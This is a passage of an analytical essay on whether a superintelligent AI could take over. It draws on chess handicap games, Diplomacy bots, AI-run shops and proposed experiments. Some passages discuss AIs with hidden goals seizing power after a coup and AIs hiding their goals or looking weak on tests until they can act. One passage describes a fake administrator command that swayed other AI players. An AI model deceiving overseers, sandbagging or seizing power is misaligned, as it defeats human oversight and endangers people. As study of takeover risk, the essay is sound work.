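The AI's goals might also involve people, such as getting them to adopt a religion or live by its rules. It would then face the same problem as a human ruler, although it might be much better at solving it. The AI might not be a single actor, either. Grace points out that many copies of a very capable AI could work for different owners, in which case the AI as a whole would have no aim.

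### Advantages that nobody would use

Bostrom separated having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale argues that willingness should be part of the definition, because an option that an actor would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly be decisive. His example is an engineered disease that would kill 99% of people and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might find this acceptable, but a democracy would not, so the same weapon could give the group a decisive advantage but not the democracy.

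His proposal fits Baldwin's rule that an estimate of power should specify who is using it. It also helps explain threats. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that a leader can reveal, such as nuclear weapons, from those that rivals could neutralize if they knew about them. A leader can gain from a revealed weapon by threatening to use it, though the threat has little effect if everyone knows the leader would never carry it out. Threatening to use a secret weapon gives the secret away, so the leader must use the weapon or gain nothing from it.

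But willingness can change quickly. In September 1939 Britain accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. In July 1943 its bombers started a firestorm in Hamburg, and the raids on the city that summer killed more than 30,000 people. A rival that had treated Britain's scruples of 1939 as a fixed limit on its power would have been badly wrong. Pimpale's definition also lets an analyst explain away a failed forecast by concluding that the leader never had the will, which was Baldwin's complaint about explanations of this kind.

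Delaney calls an advantage decisive if its holder has a negligible chance of failing, and overwhelming if the holder would also lose almost nothing by succeeding. An analyst can then estimate separately whether the leader could win, what it would lose by winning, and whether this particular leader would accept those losses.

Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage. According to Dialogue Review, he reasoned that people dislike staking everything on a gamble, human groups fear splits among their own members, and governments have to consider the moral and financial costs. An AI might have none of these restraints.

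The first reason is easy to put into numbers. Suppose an actor controls a share *s* of the world and can gamble it all for a chance *p* of controlling everything. If it values a share *s* at *s*ᵃ, with the whole world worth 1 and nothing worth 0, it should gamble when

p > sᵃ

An actor with an exponent of 1 values every extra bit of the world equally, while one with a lower exponent cares more about keeping what it has.

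| Share held now | Chance of success needed if a = 1 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 76% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 40% |

A cautious government that controlled a quarter of the world would want good odds of success before attempting a takeover, while an AI that controlled 1% and was indifferent to risk would accept terrible odds. But an AI would not necessarily be indifferent to risk. If its developers could make it cautious, it would attempt far fewer takeovers, including some that would have succeeded.

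### Getting the AI to obey

A human leader also needs the AI to do what it is told. The leader's power over the AI has its own scope, because an AI that reliably writes software on request might not hand over a country it had conquered. Forethought warns that if the AI used in a coup had hidden goals of its own, the coup might succeed only for the AI to then take power for itself.

A commenter on the forum copy of the report *AI-enabled coups* points out that attempting such a coup makes this outcome more likely, because the plotters have to trust the AI with the seizure of power and can't easily use other people to control it. The commenter adds that if the AI did return power to them, this would be good evidence that developers had learned to make AI obey.

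Suppose a group thinks its AI has an 80% chance of taking over a country and a 90% chance of being loyal. If the two are independent, the group gets the country 72% of the time and the AI gets it 8% of the time. The group can't easily check the loyalty estimate, because a disloyal AI has good reason to behave well until it has power. Researchers have trained AI systems that hide their goals until they get a chance to act on them. A weaker AI would be easier to check but would give the group less of an advantage.

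Rivals could exploit these doubts. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in an American AI during training, or merely claim to have done so. If American commanders could not rule this out, they might not dare to use the AI for anything important. A false claim would take almost no effort, though it would work less well if the Americans could inspect their own systems well.

Complete obedience also has a drawback, because a leader whose AI will do anything can't easily make credible promises. Delaney considers whether the United States could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. China might then have less reason to attack American data centres. He suspects the United States would be reluctant to limit itself this much.

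## What evidence could settle the disagreement

An optimist and a sceptic could agree about everything that happened in Vietnam, Gaza and the Strait of Hormuz and still disagree about what a superintelligence could do. More cases of that kind probably won't change many minds. Experiments might change more if both sides stated their predictions in advance.

### Why the cases so far don't decide it

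The optimists' claim is about an AI that is *sufficiently* superior, so they could answer any failure by saying the AI was still too weak, much as Baldwin's analyst could always blame the leaders. Sceptics could similarly attribute every success to a weak target, such as the Iraqi army of 1991 or the Aztecs during the smallpox epidemic. These explanations may well be right, but neither side is making a testable prediction if it can explain every outcome this way.

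Today's AI is also not superintelligent, though bots forecast roughly as well as professionals and AI out-argues champion debaters in short text conversations. An optimist therefore has little reason to change his mind when one of these systems fails to get people to cooperate.

In a few past cases the stronger side was decades ahead, but most of these are remembered successes, like that of Cortés. A fairer study would list every war and expedition in which one side was, say, 20 years ahead, and only then look up what that side wanted and whether it got it. Even ten successes out of ten couldn't rule out a 26% failure rate, because a side that fails that often still has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

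### Two predictions

Both sides can restate their views as predictions about a curve. Choose a task that consists of getting people to do something they would not otherwise do, and give it to a series of increasingly capable AIs. Optimists should predict that the success rate keeps rising towards 100%. Sceptics should predict that it levels off well below that, because some people will refuse whatever anyone says or offers. One formula can describe both:

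S = L / (1 + e^(m − c))

Here S is the success rate, c is the AI's capability measured in steps, L is the ceiling that S approaches, and m is the step at which S reaches half the ceiling. Suppose the optimist expects L to be 100% and m to be 3, while the sceptic expects L to be 40% and m to be 2.

| Capability step | Optimist's prediction | Sceptic's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% |
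| 2 | 27% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 29% |
| 5 | 88% | 38% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why early results are hard to interpret. Researchers would need nearly 6,000 attempts at step 1 to have a good chance of telling the two curves apart, but only about 40 at step 3. In practice nobody knows the shape of the curves, so the early data are even less useful than this example suggests.

### Chess with missing pieces

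Chess is one of the few activities in which AI has been far better than humans for years. Researchers can measure how much material an engine's skill can make up for by removing some of its pieces before the game.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to answer a claim by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, that nobody can expect to win against a superior opponent. titotal is an amateur rated about 1100 and Stockfish is rated about 3550, which gives titotal roughly a one in 1.3 million chance in a normal game. With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding bad mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Exchanges increase the human's relative lead. In the usual points system, the human starts with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Once all the knights and bishops are gone,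 the lead is 27 to 18, or 50%.

Stockfish was much harder to beat with only a rook missing. titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win.

Stockfish was probably the wrong engine for the test in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. It plans as though its opponent will find the best replies, and a player who is a queen down has no good plan against such an opponent. A reader made this point under a forum copy of the essay and added that engines that model their opponents as strong but fallible do extremely well without a queen.

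*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) compared two versions of a chess engine, both playing without a queen against the same opponent. The engine explores a tree of possible moves and replies. In the ordinary version, the imagined opponent's replies improve as the engine thinks longer. In Joshi's version, they stop improving after a set number of looks, and the engine then picks replies in the proportions it has found so far. The imagined opponent therefore keeps making mistakes while the engine's own planning gets deeper.

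| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, examining more than 800 positions did not help an engine that was missing its queen, but only because the engine's model of its opponent was wrong. This is a warning to sceptics, because a plateau in another test might also disappear with a better method. Joshi tested his own invention against a single opponent, however, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others.

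Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine project, has built special versions for handicap games, and these have played many strong humans.

| Missing material | Human opponent | Speed | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, 2024 | Rapid and blitz | Lost 3–7 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Rapid and blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, 2025 | Classical | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
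| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Bullet (even faster) | Drew |

All five opponents are grandmasters. The Navara, Liang and Benjamin scores come from a Vietnamese news report in VnExpress, *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, and Nakamura's comes from Kaufman (2025), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Larry Kaufman, also a grandmaster, runs the bots on his home computers. Navara beat an ordinary version of the engine, and Liang lost to one adapted for handicap play. The engine was already superhuman when it lost to Navara, yet within about a year it could give some of the world's best blitz players a knight and still win easily. Optimists can fairly cite this as a case where the curve kept rising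 after many people would have expected it to stop.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to achieve a winning score over 30 games against an engine that had given up its queen for a knight. Strong players played more than 400 games at the slower of the time limits offered, and only Xiong achieved a winning score.

Having more time to think also helped the humans a great deal. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the engine started 31 games without one of its rooks. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. The same engine had done even better against grandmasters averaging 2714 when they also had to play at blitz speed.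 Kaufman estimates that the longer time limit improved the humans' play by about 600 rating points, a gap at which the lower-rated player would expect to score only about 3%. If time helps as much in conflicts, a target that has years to respond may need far less skill than one that has weeks.

Even the winners in Jerusalem had little margin for error. All of them played with at least 97% accuracy against the engine, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90–92%.

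Chess leaves out much that matters here. Both players see the whole board, nobody invents new pieces, and pieces can't change sides. titotal thinks that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the cleverer side, but also that an AI caught early might face every army in the world while depending on people for its electricity. Nobody knows whether humanity's advantage over such an AI would be equivalent to a pawn or three queens. The prize rules also excluded anyone suspected of using an engine, whereas a real target would use the best AI it could get. A chess player takes what he wants, in Schelling's sense, so chess bears much more on destroying an army than on governing a country.

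### Diplomacy

The board game *Diplomacy* comes closer to testing influence. Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War and compete for territory. They talk privately before each turn, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, it played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. There were 82 human players, according to a forum post, *Human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*.

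Cicero's wins don't show whether it was good at getting other players to act. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people, and asked everyone to write down their intended moves before any conversation. If England asked Germany to move to Sweden, and Germany went there instead of where it had planned, the researchers counted this as persuasion. This measure is very close to Baldwin's definition of power, because the researchers had a record of what the target would otherwise have done.

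Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, won nearly every game, even against top players. But it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the humans, who could reliably tell which player was the AI. In another 180 games, all seven players were copies of Cicero and only three could send messages. Players who sent the most useful kind of message gained about 0.2 more supply centres, the territories that decide the game, than those who sent random messages from old games, though the true difference could be zero. Those playing France gained 2.8 more supply centres than those playing Russia.

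Both sides can cite Cicero's results in Diplomacy. Cicero won, as optimists expect a superior AI to do, and it did so without much of the influence that sceptics think such an AI would lack. But an AI can win that way only where good moves are enough. Cicero would probably have done worse in a game whose winner needed the other players' consent.

Part of Meta's success at Diplomacy came from moves that people avoid. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a professional player says he still won't fully play one of the openings for Germany used by Diplodocus, Meta's system for Diplomacy without talking, because it stakes everything on a single alliance. So an AI may gain from taking risks that people avoid, as well as from skill.

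*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose language models without special training for the game. Each played France in 20 games against six copies of the same small model. Scores rose with the models' general ability (a correlation of 0.65), as optimists predict. However, of the two best models, OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when the players could not talk but by only 0.65 when they could, a lead that may be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's friendships made it reluctant to take its allies' territory. The other players also tended to like a player less as its army grew, which resembles balancing.

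Two further results show how easily such tests can mislead. New instructions that strongly discouraged defensive play raised one small model's wins as France from three in ten to nine in ten, so a low score may reflect poor instructions more than a lack of ability. When the researchers had a model send the others a fake administrator's command, the command shifted their allegiances more than twice as far as the best ordinary argument did. People don't have that weakness, so games played only among AIs may exaggerate how far an AI could influence people.

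Players in *Diplomacy* can hide their intentions, but the stakes are small because a player who gives in loses only a game. In an anonymous league, victims of a broken promise can't easily punish it in later games, and the human players had no AI advisers.

### AI shopkeepers

Running a business requires forecasting, bargaining, local knowledge and other people's labour all at once, and profit is harder to redefine afterwards than "influence". In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, and Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves when it asked. The shop lost money. Customers talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for soft drinks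 that cost about $15.

With newer models and better tools, the shop mostly made money later that year. But when reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in their newsroom, they persuaded it to give away almost everything, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

In these cases, people were influencing the AI. The debating experiments measured how well an AI persuades, but a leader's AI would also have to resist persuasion, and the two abilities may not improve together. An AI that negotiates well would be of little use to an occupier if a villager could talk it out of enforcing a curfew.

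Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which an AI starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. In November 2025 the best model finished with about $5,500 on average, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Results were still rising and far below that estimate, so this test can't yet show whether they will level off.

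The shops had no serious competitors, the sums were tiny, and many customers were playing with the machine for fun. Nobody stood to lose a livelihood if the machine succeeded. A business that threatened to bankrupt its neighbours would face more determined opposition, and those neighbours could consult an AI too.

### Four feasible tests

Researchers could run each of these tests with successive generations of AI, publishing both sides' predictions first.

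| Test | Design | Result favouring optimists | Result favouring sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams with weaker AI against a stronger AI alone | Rival firms or simulated crises, with gaps of different sizes between the two AIs | The lone AI wins more and more as the gap widens | Human teams hold their own even with a much older AI |
| Persuasion by a declared adversary | People know the messages come from a hostile side's AI and also hear replies from their own side for weeks | Stronger models get more people to act, despite the replies | Stronger models get no more people to act than weaker ones |
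| Forecasting gains by horizon | Each model forecasts events from one month to five years ahead, and researchers compare it with a simple rule | Each generation beats the rule further into the future | The advantage disappears at about the same distance for every generation |
| AI-planned public projects facing local opposition | Towns with a disputed project get an AI planner or ordinary consultants by lot, with equal budgets | AI-planned projects win over opponents more often, and more so with each generation | The designs improve but opponents block them just as often |

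Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers competing with a firm that is entirely AI. They argue that an AI takeover requires powerful AIs with long-term goals to exist and, in several important fields, to be far more useful than AIs that only do short tasks. If the two firms did about equally well over several years, it would seem doubtful that the second condition is met.

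Chess offers a rough precedent for this contest. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, appeared in 2017, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. Chess is a game of pure calculation, so human teams might keep their advantage longer in business, where someone has to win over customers and employees, but they could lose it there too.

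For the persuasion test, researchers should count acts that require some sacrifice, such as handing over money or giving up a benefit. If 20% of people comply without any message and the AI raises that to 22%, detecting the difference takes about 6,500 people in each group. That is feasible, since similar experiments have recruited more. Making the adversary's hostility real is harder. Volunteers who read messages from an imaginary enemy know that nothing will happen to them if they give in, and putting them in actual danger would be unethical.

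The forecasting test is slow because five-year questions take five years to resolve, and past events are a poor replacement when a model may have learned the outcomes in training. Barak and Edelman suggest a faster test, adding noise and unpredictability to the simulated tasks that AIs learn from and measuring how much advantage larger models keep over smaller ones. If that advantage disappeared as the noise increased, the result would support their view, but it would not show whether politics is as noisy as the simulation.

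The public projects would give the most direct evidence about water systems like Fukuyama's, but they would also take the longest. Researchers would need about 40 towns in each group to show that AI planning doubles the success rate from 30% to 60%. They would need about 350 in each group to detect a rise to 40%, which is probably more than any government would agree to. A small trial that found no improvement would therefore be weak evidence that AI planning doesn't help.

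### Evidence that comes too late

Weaker AIs are safer to test, but their results are less informative. Suppose someone thinks the optimist's and the sceptic's curves equally likely. By Bayes' rule, each new result multiplies the odds by

(chance of the result if the optimist is right) / (chance if the sceptic is right)

A success at step 1 multiplies the odds that the optimist is right by only about 1.1, and a failure barely changes them. A success at step 5 multiplies those odds by 2.3, and a failure divides them by about five. So the most useful evidence would come from systems that might already be able to do serious harm.

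Nobody could learn whether some aims, such as disarming a nuclear rival, are achievable without attempting them. The holder of the best AI may also have good reasons to hide or exaggerate its test results.

An AI that intended to act against people would have a reason to look weak. One reader replied to titotal that no superintelligence would let people discover there was a fight until it had guaranteed victory. If that is right, years of reassuring tests would fit both views equally well. The argument has the same weakness as the word "sufficiently", because no reassuring result could count against it. Its defenders could make it testable by naming signs they expect to find, such as AIs that perform better when they have no reason to think anyone is testing them.

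People therefore have to choose what to do before the question is settled. How sure they need to be depends on the measure they are considering. Let *p* be the chance that an advantage in AI would be decisive, *D* the loss if someone used it, *e* the share of that loss that a measure would prevent, and *C* what the measure costs. The measure is worth taking if

p × e × D > C

Suppose *D* is 100. Repairing software flaws and isolating nuclear launch systems might cost 1 and prevent 20% of the loss, so these measures are worthwhile if *p* is above 5%. A preventive war might cause a loss of 40 and prevent half the loss, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 80%. Someone who puts *p* at 10% and someone who puts it at 70% should both support the first two measures and reject the war, although they disagree strongly about superintelligence.

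These inputs are guesses, and *e* is probably the hardest to estimate, since a strong enough AI might get past any defence a country could install beforehand. But the cheap measures would be worthwhile over a wide range of values. Even if they prevented only 5% of the loss, they would make sense for anyone who put *p* above 20%.
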